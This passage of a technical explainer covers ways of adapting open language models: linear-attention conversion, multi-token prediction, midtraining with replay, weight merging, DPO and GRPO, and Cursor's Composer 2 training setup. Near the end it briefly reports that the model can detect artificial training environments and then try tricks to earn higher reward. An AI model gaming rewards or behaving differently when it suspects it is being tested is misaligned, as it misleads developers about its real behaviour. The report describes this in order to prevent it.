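y_t = q_t S_t

Here k, v and q are the key, value and query vectors for token t, y is the output, and F controls how quickly older information fades. If the vectors have 128 entries, the matrix S has 128 × 128 entries however long the text is. But it can't hold every detail of a long text, so most developers keep full attention in some layers.

The old attention weights can supply k, v and q, but they have no equivalent of F or of the gates that control what the new layer stores and outputs. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) estimates F and the gates from the original model's attention patterns. It matched the recovery achieved by simple copying with 4.9 to 9.2 times fewer training tokens.

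Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, converted several Qwen3 models. They first trained a linear replacement for each attention layer to reproduce that layer's output. They then swapped in the replacements one at a time, measured the effect on recall and common-sense reasoning, and kept full attention in the quarter of the layers where replacement hurt recall most relative to reasoning. Finally, they trained the whole model to match the original's predictions, then on longer inputs. The whole process took 2.3 billion tokens, compared with about 7 billion to 400 billion for the earlier methods they list. They report performance comparable to the originals, and better results on long inputs. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) also keeps a quarter of the full-attention layers when converting Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B-RL.

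A more expensive project shows how quality changes as fewer layers use full attention. In *Super Apriel*, Ostapenko, Li and colleagues (2026) started from ServiceNow's Apriel 1.6, a descendant of the enlarged Pixtral model. They gave each of its 48 layers four interchangeable versions: full attention, attention limited to the last 4,096 tokens, and two kinds of linear attention. Distillation took 266 billion tokens and about 70,000 H100 chip-hours, and supervised fine-tuning followed. The operator can choose a version for each layer to suit the task. The table shows some of the combinations the team recommends, with speeds measured on texts of 32,000 tokens.

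| Full-attention layers | Windowed layers | Linear layers | Average score | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 0 | 74.2 | 1.0× |
| 12 | 26 | 10 | 71.1 | 2.9× |
| 3 | 25 | 20 | 69.7 | 4.8× |
| 0 | 30 | 18 | 66.8 | 6.2× |
| 0 | 16 | 32 | 60.2 | 6.9× |
| 0 | 10 | 38 | 57.2 | 10.7× |

The original model averaged 73.9, so most of its full attention was unnecessary for these tests. The score fell sharply only when linear layers also replaced many of the windowed layers. Applications that must find exact details in long documents may need more full attention than it takes to maintain the average score.

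The repair data mattered more than the training algorithm. In an earlier ServiceNow conversion, the model's reasoning collapsed after distillation on ordinary pretraining text but was preserved when the data was worked solutions and structured code. Ostapenko and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on particular attention circuits, and that the replacement layers can learn what those circuits do only from examples that use them.

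### Multi-token prediction

A developer can also speed up a model without removing anything. Multi-token prediction adds a few small layers that predict several tokens ahead. In a technique called speculative decoding, the main model then checks these predictions together in one pass and keeps those consistent with its own. It needs fewer passes to generate a text when more of the predictions are accepted.

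Cursor added new prediction layers to Composer 2, starting from random weights, and trained them on the same data mix as the rest of the model. It used self-distillation, training the new layers to match the main model's full set of scores for possible next tokens at each position, rather than only the token that appeared in the text. This gives the layers more information per example and trains them to predict what the main model will write, which is their purpose.

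Cursor first trained these layers on top of a checkpoint from the middle of midtraining. It then trained them jointly with the main model during the long-input phase and the short round of supervised fine-tuning that followed. The joint training presumably kept the guesses accurate as the main model changed.

Prediction layers can sometimes keep working after other changes to the model's structure. Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues moved Nemotron-3-Super's prediction layers to the pruned model and found that they worked about as well as before. Further training then raised the average number of tokens accepted per check from 3.45 to 4.34. In a separate measurement of server throughput, multi-token prediction more than tripled the unpruned model's speed, while pruning alone roughly doubled it.

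The layers can also speed up training. Nvidia (2026) trained them in a separate stage after pretraining and later used them to speed up rollouts in reinforcement learning, according to its model card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

### New tokenizers and vision encoders

A new tokenizer can represent a language or a technical field in fewer tokens, so the model needs less computation to process such text. But each token has its own row of weights in the model's input table, and usually another in its output table. In Apriel 1.6, with 131,072 tokens and vectors of 5,120 numbers, one such table holds about 671 million weights. Rows for new tokens have no trained values, so a common approach is to start each one from the average of the rows for the old tokens that spelled the same text, then train further. Changing the tokenizer also makes distillation from the original model harder, because the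 two models' output probabilities no longer cover the same tokens.

A developer can let a text model read images by attaching a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into vectors. A small projection network then converts these vectors into a form the language model can use. Pixtral already had both networks, but ServiceNow had to realign them after adding layers to the language model. *Apriel-1.5-15B-Thinker* describes how ServiceNow trained only the projection network in this step, using image captions, documents and instructions. Keeping the encoder and the language model frozen protected the language model's existing skills during this step, though ServiceNow later trained all three parts together.

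### When a change is worth its cost

Changing a model's structure to reduce the computing it needs is worthwhile only if the model is used enough. Super Apriel's distillation took about 70,000 chip-hours. At 2.9 times the original speed, the model does the same work with about 65 per cent fewer chip-hours. It would therefore save as many chip-hours as the distillation used after doing work that would have kept roughly twelve H100 chips running for a year at the original speed. This estimate leaves out failed experiments, fine-tuning and the loss of quality. A company that serves millions of requests a day could reach that point quickly, but a small internal tool might never be used enough to reach it.

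Developers have less reason to enlarge a model now that they can choose from so many sizes. Enlarging one makes most sense when no suitable model fits the available hardware, as when ServiceNow wanted the strongest reasoning model that would run on a single chip.

Newer starting models also leave less to gain from changing the structure. Nvidia left the attention in Nemotron-3-Super unchanged because only 8 of the model's 88 blocks use it. Existing software can be another obstacle. Nvidia had to prune every layer of another type in that model by the same amount because its serving software couldn't handle layers of different sizes, and ServiceNow switched off a standard optimisation in its benchmark tests because the linear layers were numerically unstable. Changing the structure can also make it harder for outsiders to establish which model the weights came from.

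Many developers avoid changing a model's structure mainly because repairing the model afterwards can take tens or hundreds of billions of tokens of training and still leave some skills weaker. Developers who mostly want new knowledge or better behaviour can use that compute to train the existing network instead. Those who want speed can add prediction layers or store the weights at lower numerical precision, without changing the main network's structure.

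## Adding knowledge through midtraining

A developer who keeps the network's structure unchanged can spend the whole budget on training its weights. For a company with a large private archive, midtraining is the main way to put the archive's contents into the model, instead of having a search tool fetch documents for every question. The developer selects the documents, rewrites some of them, adds replay data, finds a learning rate with short pilot runs, trains the model, and then repairs the skills that training damaged. Thomson's midtraining was worthwhile only because of this last step.

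### Selecting and rewriting the documents

Thomson Reuters started with more than 19 trillion tokens of public and proprietary text, including decades of news, contracts, regulatory filings, statutes and case law. The company and its data supplier, DatologyAI, reduced this to a training mix of 200 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of the original. The mix has three roughly equal parts: selected proprietary documents, synthetic text based on them, and general replay data.

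Chen and colleagues converted every source to a common format, removed duplicates from sources that had many, and capped documents at 256,000 tokens. Then, before selecting any data, they removed text that shared a 13-gram (a run of 13 words or tokens) with any of their test questions, so that no later step could bring test material back in. Next, they filtered out short, repetitive or badly formatted documents, and sampled more heavily from the remaining documents that resembled the model's future tasks.

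A language model then rewrote some of the selected documents. For example, it turned a court opinion about Wisconsin prisoners challenging their transfer to other prisons, written in dense prose full of citations, into a case study. The case study sets out the legal questions, analyses each one, and ends with further questions and their answers. It has the same facts but fewer citations, and it separates the court's conclusions from the rules behind them. It also looks more like the material used in post-training, which reduces the mismatch between midtraining and post-training. However, the rewriting model can introduce errors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data contains hallucinations and plan to work on this in their next round of data selection.

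They developed the recipe on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using public text in place of the private archive. To find out which benchmarks could detect improvement, they tested twelve checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, from 1 billion to 3.9 trillion training tokens, and kept the tasks on which scores rose reliably with training. Fewer than a third of the tasks had a rank correlation above 0.7 between training tokens and score. A developer who compares data mixes on benchmarks that haven't been checked this way may therefore be comparing mostly noise.

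The selection is quite different for a coding agent. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) describe a data mix that Nvidia used on two of its Nemotron 3.5 base models. About 41 per cent of the mix is proposed code changes with their discussions, 20 per cent is whole code repositories, and 10 per cent is agent traces, which are records of AI agents working through tasks. Because many repositories are collections of unrelated scripts, they kept only those in which enough files (20 per cent for most languages) were linked to others in the same repository.

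### Replay data and forgetting

Neural networks use the same weights for many skills, so an update that improves predictions on case law can make the model worse at programming. The training loss won't show this if the training data contains no code. Large models usually lose particular skills gradually rather than suddenly, which makes the forgetting harder to notice. Replay counteracts this by mixing general text into the training data, so that the loss also rises when older skills get worse.

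The replay data from DatologyAI contained web text, mathematics, code, text in several languages and a small amount of instruction data. The quality of replay data seems to matter. In tests, replacing a public replay mix with DatologyAI's raised the average score on three coding benchmarks by 5.4 points and the scores on two reading-comprehension tests by 7.2 and 4.5 points. However, DatologyAI co-wrote this part of the report and sells data curation, so an independent comparison would be useful.

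Developers disagree on how much replay to use. According to Mo and colleagues, pretraining data made up 60 per cent of the midtraining mix for Zamba-v1. For Phi-4, 70 per cent of the midtraining tokens (175 billion of 250 billion) came from earlier stages. Singhal and colleagues used 20 per cent and found no clear benefit from using 40 per cent. During 65 billion tokens of training with 20 per cent replay, their larger model's average scores on general knowledge, mathematics, code and common sense all stayed within 1.2 points of their starting values. The right share probably depends on how different the new data is and how high the learning rate is.

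### The learning rate and the training run

Chen and colleagues chose the peak learning rate for each of their two models by running short pilots that varied only that rate and picking the one with the lowest stable loss. Training became unstable at the highest rates, and the loss fell too slowly at the lowest. The chosen rate also produced the best model after merging, so the pilot runs did not need to include the repair step.

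Each training step in the full run used 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, so 200 billion tokens take about 48,000 steps. After a warm-up, the learning rate fell in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the step number, and then fell linearly to its minimum over the last 20 per cent of the run. The 1/√t rule does not depend on the planned length of the run, so a developer can extend the main phase without changing the schedule.

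Midtraining the larger model took 128 B200 chips just under 12 days, about 41 per cent of the chip-hours in its final training. Chen and colleagues convert this to 2.5 × 10²³ operations by assuming that the chips ran at 85 per cent of their peak speed, which is probably much too high. The usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives only about 2 × 10²² for 200 billion tokens, so the chip-hours are the more reliable measure.

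A high learning rate can badly damage a model's existing skills even when the training data includes replay data. Singhal and colleagues midtrained the smaller of their two models on 100 billion tokens at three learning rates. Its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 79.7 to 78.8 at a rate of 10⁻⁵, to 74.3 at 3 × 10⁻⁵, and to 61.7 at 5 × 10⁻⁵. They still chose the highest rate for this model's main run because the lowest had brought smaller gains in agentic coding. For the larger model, they chose 10⁻⁵ to protect its general skills.

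Midtraining on short sequences can also weaken a model's ability to handle long inputs. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, midtrained IBM's Granite-3.3-8B on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. On the RULER retrieval test, the model still scored 89.0 with inputs of that length, but its score at 128,000 tokens fell from 59.1 to 6.5. Thomson, trained on sequences of the same length, also lost some of its long-input ability. An extra stage of long-input training restored it, but Chen and colleagues left this stage out of the final recipe because merging and later post-training were largely enough.

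Singhal and colleagues avoided the problem by midtraining at a sequence length of 256,000 tokens. After a further long-input stage, their smaller model scored 83.8 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 81.3 for a version without midtraining. Training on long sequences takes more memory and computation, but it may still suit developers who work with long documents.

### Recovering lost skills by merging

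Model merging, in its simplest form, averages the weights from before and after midtraining:

w = (1 − a)·w_before + a·w_after

The developer chooses a, the share of the midtrained weights, and applies the formula to every weight in the network. Suppose midtraining moved one weight from 0.20 to 0.50 and another from −0.10 to −0.14. With a = 0.3, each weight keeps 30 per cent of its change, so the merged weights are 0.29 and −0.112. Setting a to 0 gives the old model, and setting it to 1 gives the midtrained one.

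This works because one model descends from the other. Two networks trained separately from random weights would generally store similar skills in different places, so their average would be useless. *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation* (2026) cites earlier findings that merging related low-loss checkpoints can produce capable models at a range of ratios.

Merging is helpful only if skills do not change in simple proportion to the weights. If a = 0.3 always kept 30 per cent of the new knowledge and restored 70 per cent of the lost skills, the developer would just be trading one for the other. In practice the relationship is often curved. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) merged a clinical language model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that performance did not rise or fall steadily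 as the ratio changed. A developer therefore has to test several ratios. The paper's nine merged versions took 40 minutes to make, compared with more than 18 hours for instruction fine-tuning on a single B200 chip, but the 40 minutes did not include testing, which can easily take longer than the merging.

The best ratio varies considerably between projects. *Soro* (2026), on a Tajik model built from Google's Gemma 3, reports the best results with about 80 per cent Soro weights and 20 per cent Gemma weights. Chen and colleagues had more success with a smaller share of new weights, though they don't give the final ratio. One likely reason is that the Soro developers chose their ratio by its average score on Tajik benchmarks, while Chen and colleagues also counted general skills. A developer can also set a limit in advance, as in *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model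 Adaptation*, which uses the largest share of new weights that still preserves the original model's reasoning behaviour.

Merging alone does not always restore enough of a model's performance on long inputs. When Runwal and colleagues combined 85 per cent of the midtrained Granite weights with 15 per cent of the original ones, the RULER score at 128,000 tokens rose only from 6.5 to 11.3. A short period of training on long inputs after the merge raised it to 42.2. The same training without the merge raised it to 38.4, so merging helped a little, but most of the recovery came from the training. Neither version regained the original score of 59.1.

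Repair is especially important for a model that has already been through post-training. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that each stage of OLMo-3's post-training made the model harder to fine-tune. Across nine learning rates, neither supervised fine-tuning nor self-distillation alone outperformed the post-trained model, but a merging method did. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' experience that midtraining does the most damage to skills learned in post-training. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) also merges each medical model with its original instruction-tuned version to restore its ability to follow instructions. *Model Merging* (2026) calls such repairs common, though perhaps less systematically studied than other uses of merging.

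### Thomson's sweep

Chen and colleagues then tested how the strength of midtraining and the merging ratio interact. They used four learning rates (2 × 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵) and four token budgets (20, 40, 100 and 200 billion). They merged each resulting model with the one from before midtraining, at ratios from 1:9 to 10:0 (values of a from 0.1 to 1), and then gave every version the same amount of post-training.

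The study defines the strength of midtraining as the learning rate multiplied by the number of tokens. By this measure, the strongest run was 100 times as strong as the weakest. After post-training, the models that best combined legal and other target skills with general skills were those that had undergone strong midtraining followed by a conservative merge, which kept less of the midtrained weights. They beat more gently trained models on both target and general skills. With strong enough midtraining and a suitable merge ratio, they also beat a model that had skipped midtraining, even on general skills.

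This is surprising because a gentle run and a strong run scaled back by merging can both end up close to the original weights. Perhaps the strong run learns more from the documents than the gentle run does, and some of that learning survives when merging shrinks the changes to the weights. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The sweep's scores are standardised, so they show which versions did better but not whether the gain was large enough to notice in use. Chen and colleagues do not say which model size they used or whether they repeated the runs. Their measure of strength treats 20 billion tokens at the highest learning rate the same as 200 billion at the lowest, although the second model was trained on ten times as much data. The strongest run is at the edge of the range they tested, so an even stronger one might have done better.

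Another problem is that the post-training budget was fixed, so the midtrained models received more training in total than the model without midtraining. The sweep doesn't show whether using that extra compute for more post-training would have worked better. Chen and colleagues argue that repairing a model through post-training takes more training as the forgetting gets worse, which is plausible, but a direct comparison would be stronger evidence. Other developers can reasonably copy the method of training hard and testing several merges, but they will have to find their own ratio.

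### Composer 2 and the value of a lower loss

Cursor midtrained Kimi K2.5 in three phases, all on a data mix dominated by code. It spent most of the compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended these to 256,000 in a shorter phase, and finished with a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on selected coding tasks. Each doubling of the amount of training reduced the loss on Cursor's private codebase by roughly the same amount. Cursor wanted a specialist model for programming, so forgetting mattered less to it than to Thomson Reuters.

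Lowering the loss seems to have been worthwhile, since lower loss went with higher rewards in Cursor's experiment on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. Cursor midtrained three versions with amounts of compute evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, then fine-tuned each on a small dataset and measured its loss. But there were only three versions, all trained on the same recipe, and loss fell as midtraining increased, so anything else that improved with more midtraining would have predicted the rewards just as well.

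Singhal and colleagues had less success with such predictions. They tracked the loss on code repositories and agent traces, along with two tests of coding skill. All of these improved as midtraining continued, but they did not predict the results after post-training well enough to guide the recipe. One of the tests was LoCoDiff, the state-tracking test that Cursor had used to compare starting models. The model reproduced 29.8 per cent of files exactly when records of code edits made up half of a 10-billion-token mix, compared with 1.3 per cent for a mix without them. Training on such records can therefore raise the LoCoDiff score far more than it improves the agent.

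The two findings are compatible. Loss may track the progress of one recipe well but still be a poor way to compare recipes. Singhal and colleagues compared recipes by giving each midtrained model the same short round of supervised fine-tuning, on 33 billion tokens, and testing the result. This takes much more compute than measuring the loss, but gains that appeared after the short round generally carried over to a full round of 100 billion tokens.

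### Making Llama respond to reinforcement learning

Midtraining can also prepare a model for later training. In 2025, Wang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on two base models of similar size, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen's answers grew steadily longer and better. Llama's answers typically began with an empty answer box and then repeated themselves until they reached the 4,096-token limit. Llama's scores improved only slightly or got worse.

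Wang and colleagues suspected that the difference came from pretraining, and tried to correct it by midtraining Llama on mathematical text, in runs of about 20 billion tokens each. Midtraining on MegaMath-Web-Pro, a refined web collection, led to large gains after reinforcement learning. FineMath-4plus, another mathematical collection, helped only marginally, and the model still repeated itself.

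Wang and colleagues next replaced 10 per cent of the web text with questions and worked answers. Short answers brought no further gain after reinforcement learning until the researchers also added 1 per cent of instruction data. Long answers, in which the writer checks and revises the reasoning, helped more but made reinforcement learning unstable. They stabilised it by changing the prompt and raising the length limit in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192.

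The first stage of the final OctoThinker recipe used 200 billion tokens, of which nearly three-quarters were mathematical web text and 10 per cent were general web text. Wang and colleagues then split the training into three branches of 20 billion tokens each. Questions and answers made up 30 per cent of the data in every branch, because their trials had found little benefit from a larger share. The answers were short in one branch, long in another and a mixture of the two in the third. The table gives average scores on four mathematics benchmarks before any reinforcement learning.

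| Model size | Original Llama | After 200 billion tokens | Short answers | Mixed answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 3.3 | 15.3 | 21.6 | 21.1 | 16.1 |
| 3B | 10.6 | 21.7 | 25.5 | 27.3 | 23.5 |
| 8B | 21.1 | 28.9 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 31.8 |

At 3 billion parameters, the branch with long answers had the lowest score of the three at the end of midtraining, but it did best after reinforcement learning, performing about as well as Qwen2.5-3B. The other two were slightly behind, especially on harder problems. Similarly, in an earlier experiment, checkpoints trained on 70 billion and 100 billion tokens scored about the same, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint improved more under reinforcement learning.

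*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) suggests a possible reason for OctoThinker's success. It compares the gradients (the directions in which training would change the weights) for difficult mathematics problems with those for a wider sample. The two sets of gradients were more alike in two 3B OctoThinker models than in the original Llama. When gradients are more alike, an update that helps with one problem is more likely to help with the difficult ones too. The paper makes this comparison before any reinforcement learning, so it does not establish that the similarity caused the later gains.

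OctoThinker's results cover only mathematics, and its reinforcement learning covered only the 1B and 3B models. Some of the long answers came from DeepSeek models, so part of the improvement comes from distillation. Midtraining also helps models outside the Llama family. Runwal and colleagues midtrained seven base models from four families on about 27 billion tokens each, and all seven gained roughly 15 to 40 points on mathematics benchmarks.

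Other researchers have changed the midtraining method itself. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) trains the model on its own output before reinforcement learning, and reports that average pass@64 (the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct) rose from 44.2 to 48.1 per cent. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning during midtraining. The model reasons before predicting selected tokens and receives a reward when it predicts them correctly.

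### When midtraining adds little

Midtraining can lower the loss and still leave the finished model hardly any better. Singhal and colleagues midtrained their smaller model on 100 billion tokens, once with agent traces in the mix and once without. After identical supervised fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens, the three versions had these scores, in per cent:

| Midtraining | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
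|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Without agent traces | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| With agent traces | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

Training on ordinary code and its history raised scores by about one point on the first two tests and lowered the score on the third. Each result comes from a single training run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise, especially on Terminal-Bench. Most of the clear benefit came from the traces, which made up only about a tenth of the mix. Singhal and colleagues kept the other data partly because it helped on four of the six harnesses they tried, and partly because training on a mix of mostly traces would amount to a very long round of supervised fine-tuning, which can make later reinforcement learning less effective.

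The results also depend on which parts of the traces the model learns to predict. A trace contains both the agent's actions and the output of its tools, such as error messages and file contents. When Singhal and colleagues trained the model to predict both, it scored 27.5 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 37.8 when they trained it only on the actions. They suggest that predicting long, noisy output takes capacity away from learning how to act.

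A stronger starting model may also have less to gain. On Nvidia's larger model, 280 billion tokens of midtraining raised the score on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, from 11.7 to 15.7. Scores also rose on two of the other four benchmarks, but fell from 69.0 to 67.9 on SWE-bench Multilingual and from 53.9 to 51.8 on SWE-bench Pro. These drops did not appear after the shorter round of fine-tuning, so they may be noise, but there is no sign of a gain on either test.

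More tokens do not always help either. Runwal and colleagues midtrained the 3-billion-parameter Granite-4 Micro on different amounts of mathematics and code. Its average mathematics score rose from 26.3 to 40.2 after about 10 billion tokens and to 42.1 after 16 billion, but only to 42.4 after 31 billion. Its coding score peaked after 10 billion tokens and then declined. They measured these scores before reinforcement learning, though, and OctoThinker's results suggest that some benefits appear only after it.

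Average scores can also hide losses. When Runwal and colleagues trained Granite-3.3-8B, its average on one group of general benchmarks barely changed, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by about 5 points. The average held steady largely because the score on school mathematics, which was close to the training material, rose by nearly 18 points. Mistral-Small, the largest of the seven models they tested, lost more than 5 points on average across the same benchmarks.

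Before committing to a long run, a developer should compare a midtrained model with one that skipped midtraining, giving both the same post-training. This comparison still somewhat favours midtraining, because the midtrained model has had more compute. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the same tokens would have helped more in longer pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. For private documents, the developer should also try leaving the weights unchanged and giving the model a search tool. This may work just as well for looking up facts, and is much easier to update, for example when the law changes.

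## Post-training with preferences and reinforcement learning

Midtraining can teach a model facts and patterns without teaching it how to use them. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says midtraining taught the model about code libraries and common patterns, but not how to tell correct from incorrect code. The model learned that during reinforcement learning, along with how to use Cursor's tools.

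### The order of the stages

Post-training usually starts with the method that needs the least compute and ends with the one that needs the most. The developer can prepare the data for supervised fine-tuning and preference training in advance, but reinforcement learning requires generating and scoring new attempts throughout the run. It also works only if some attempts succeed, so the earlier stages must train the model to respond in a usable format and succeed at least some of the time.

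Reinforcement learning took far more compute than preference training for the larger Thomson model. The figures from Chen and colleagues work out at about 1,000 chip-hours for all the preference training and 50,500 for all the reinforcement learning, including the chips that scored the attempts.

Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* traces how the usual sequence of post-training stages has changed. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning, trained a reward model on human comparisons of answers, then ran reinforcement learning against that reward model. By 2024, the usual recipe in open projects such as Tülu 3 was supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning with rewards from programs that check the answers. DeepSeek-R1 made reinforcement learning the main stage in 2025, and most leading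 developers then dropped DPO.

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, suspects that DPO helps most when the fine-tuning data comes from other developers' models, because it corrects minor flaws that such data leaves. He still expects it to work for teams starting a new recipe. His guest, Finbarr Timbers, thinks fashion may explain some of the changes better than careful experiments do.

### The DPO loss

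Each training example for DPO consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. The method compares the model in training with a frozen copy from the start of the stage, called the reference:

h(x, y) = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

L = −log σ(β[h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)])

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer y after the prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference. So h is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how quickly the loss falls as the gap between the two answers grows. With a higher β, the model can reach a low loss while staying closer to the reference.

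At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so both values of h are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3. Multiplying this gap of 5 by β = 0.1 gives 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer had fallen by 1 and the rejected answer by 6, because it depends only on the gap. DPO can therefore make chosen answers less likely even as the loss falls.

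Chen and colleagues changed the loss in two ways:

L = −log σ(β[h̄(x, y_w) − h̄(x, y_l)]) + α L_SFT(x, y_w)

They replaced h with h̄, its average per token, because length alone can make h large. They also added L_SFT, the average next-token loss on the chosen answer, which rises if that answer becomes less likely. The weight α is large for datasets where the answer must contain particular facts or follow a strict format, and small or zero for those where many answers would be equally good, as with style or refusing malicious requests.

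### Thomson's two rounds of DPO

Chen and colleagues left out a separate supervised fine-tuning stage because, in their trials, it quickly damaged the model's general skills, even with a broad data mix that included replay data. DPO did much less damage. The midtraining data already contained some instructions and task-like documents, and the added loss term trained the model by direct imitation where a task needed it. This reasoning applies only if the starting model can already follow instructions.

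The first round of DPO covered a broad range of tasks and was partly meant to restore skills that earlier stages had weakened. The preference pairs for these skills came from having several open-weight models answer each prompt and a judge model from a different family compare their answers two at a time. The best answer became the chosen one. The rejected one was Thomson's own answer if it ranked third or lower, and otherwise the runner-up.

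For each of the company's own documents, a language model wrote questions that could be answered from it, and the judge used the document as an answer key. Court opinions also supplied rejected answers directly. If the task was to name the legal rules that apply to an issue, the chosen answer listed those rules and the rejected one listed other rules from the same opinion.

The best proportions of the different datasets depended on the size of the model. Chen and colleagues first searched for a good mix on the 35-billion-parameter model, where each trial took less compute. On the 397-billion-parameter model, the winning mix would have done worse than one the team had chosen by hand, so they continued the search at full size. In their tests of general skills, the first round raised the multilingual score by 9.1 per cent and the reasoning score by 5.1 per cent, relative to the scores before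 it. Coding fell by 2.9 per cent and writing by 3.3 per cent.

The second round covered research tasks, in which the model must search for evidence and write a report. In a test with news questions, Qwen3.5-397B gave its first response without using the search tools 81.4 per cent of the time. Reports written this way typically cited seven web addresses, all invented. After the first round of DPO, Thomson still skipped the search 14.0 per cent of the time.

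To correct this, Chen and colleagues took recorded research sessions, stopped them at an important decision, and had several models continue from the same point. They then paired a continuation that searched with one that answered without searching, and marked the latter as rejected. For steps in which the model summarises documents or writes the report, a judge scored how well the sources supported each version, and the team kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.10. Because both continuations share the same history, each pair isolates the effect of the decision, whereas two complete sessions would differ in too many other ways.

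This round used inputs of up to 64,000 tokens, a lower learning rate and a single pass through the data. The smaller Thomson model was not trained this way. On held-out tasks from the reinforcement learning stages, the larger model scored higher after DPO than before, both on single attempts and on the best of several.

### Comparing attempts within a group

Reinforcement learning needs a standard for judging whether an attempt was good. A reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. Older methods train a second network to predict the expected reward. Group-based methods instead sample several rollouts of the same task and use their average reward as the standard:

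A_i = r_i − mean(r)

Here r_i is the reward for rollout i, and A_i is its advantage. Training makes the tokens of a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all the rollouts for a task receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used version of the method, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table shows the effect on two groups of four rollouts.

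| Rewards | Minus the average | Then divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.00 | +0.25 three times, −0.75 | +0.58 three times, −1.73 |
| 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 | +0.0025 three times, −0.0075 | +0.58 three times, −1.73 |

In the second group, the standard deviation is only 0.0043, so dividing by it magnifies a trivial gap more than 200 times. The rollout that scored 0.99 receives the same penalty as one that failed completely.

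Cursor leaves out the division for this reason. When several rollouts in a group solve a programming task equally well, a length penalty may give a slightly longer one a slightly lower score. With the division, the model would learn from that small difference as strongly as from the difference between working and broken code.

Chen and colleagues keep the division because their training mixes tasks with different reward scales, and tasks whose rewards vary widely would otherwise dominate the updates. Both choices are reasonable, but a developer who keeps the division has to make sure that small differences in reward are real. This is difficult when another language model assigns the rewards, because it may give different scores to the same answer.

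Chen and colleagues therefore test each judge before using it. They have it score a fixed set of answers several times, then calculate:

SNR² = σ²_adv / σ²_judge − 1

The ratio divides the variance of a judge's scores across different answers to the same prompt by the variance when the judge scores the same answer again. If the two variances are equal, the apparent differences between answers are just noise. The team rejects judges whose ratio is too low. Because a judge can be consistent and still wrong, they also compare its scores with those of human experts.

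Cursor also removed GRPO's division of each rollout's loss by its length. That division penalizes each token in a long failed attempt less than each token in a short one, so the model can reduce the penalty per token by making its failed attempts longer.

### Composer 2's training environment

Cursor trains Composer 2 on simulated sessions that resemble real use of its product as closely as possible. Each rollout gets its own virtual machine with a complete development environment and the same kinds of tools that customers' agents use. Cursor also runs a separate copy of its production backend for training, so tools such as code search work as they do in the product. A few differences are deliberate. For example, some training environments check the details of tool calls more strictly to encourage precision.

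This realism is partly meant to prevent cheating. According to Cassano, the model can sometimes detect an artificial environment, and it then behaves differently and tries tricks that earn a higher reward. Behaviour learned this way may be of little use to customers.

The reward depends mainly on the quality of the solution, with extra rewards for coding style and communication. Cursor also subtracts a penalty for effort:

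C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in the rollout, and k and q control the shape of the curve. The penalty grows at a rate of (1 + kx)^−q per unit of x. For example, if k is 1 and q is 0.5, this rate falls from 1 at the start of a task to 0.1 when x reaches 99. The penalty therefore discourages wasted steps on easy tasks without preventing long work on hard ones. Cursor reports that the model learned efficient habits under this penalty, such as making several tool calls at once.

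Another problem is that a long session can exceed the amount of text the model can handle. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe how Cursor trains the model to summarise its own work. When the session reaches a set length, the software prompts the model for a summary, and the model continues from that summary and a short record of its plan and remaining tasks. The final reward applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries. A summary that leaves out something important tends to lead to a lower reward, so training makes similar summaries less likely.

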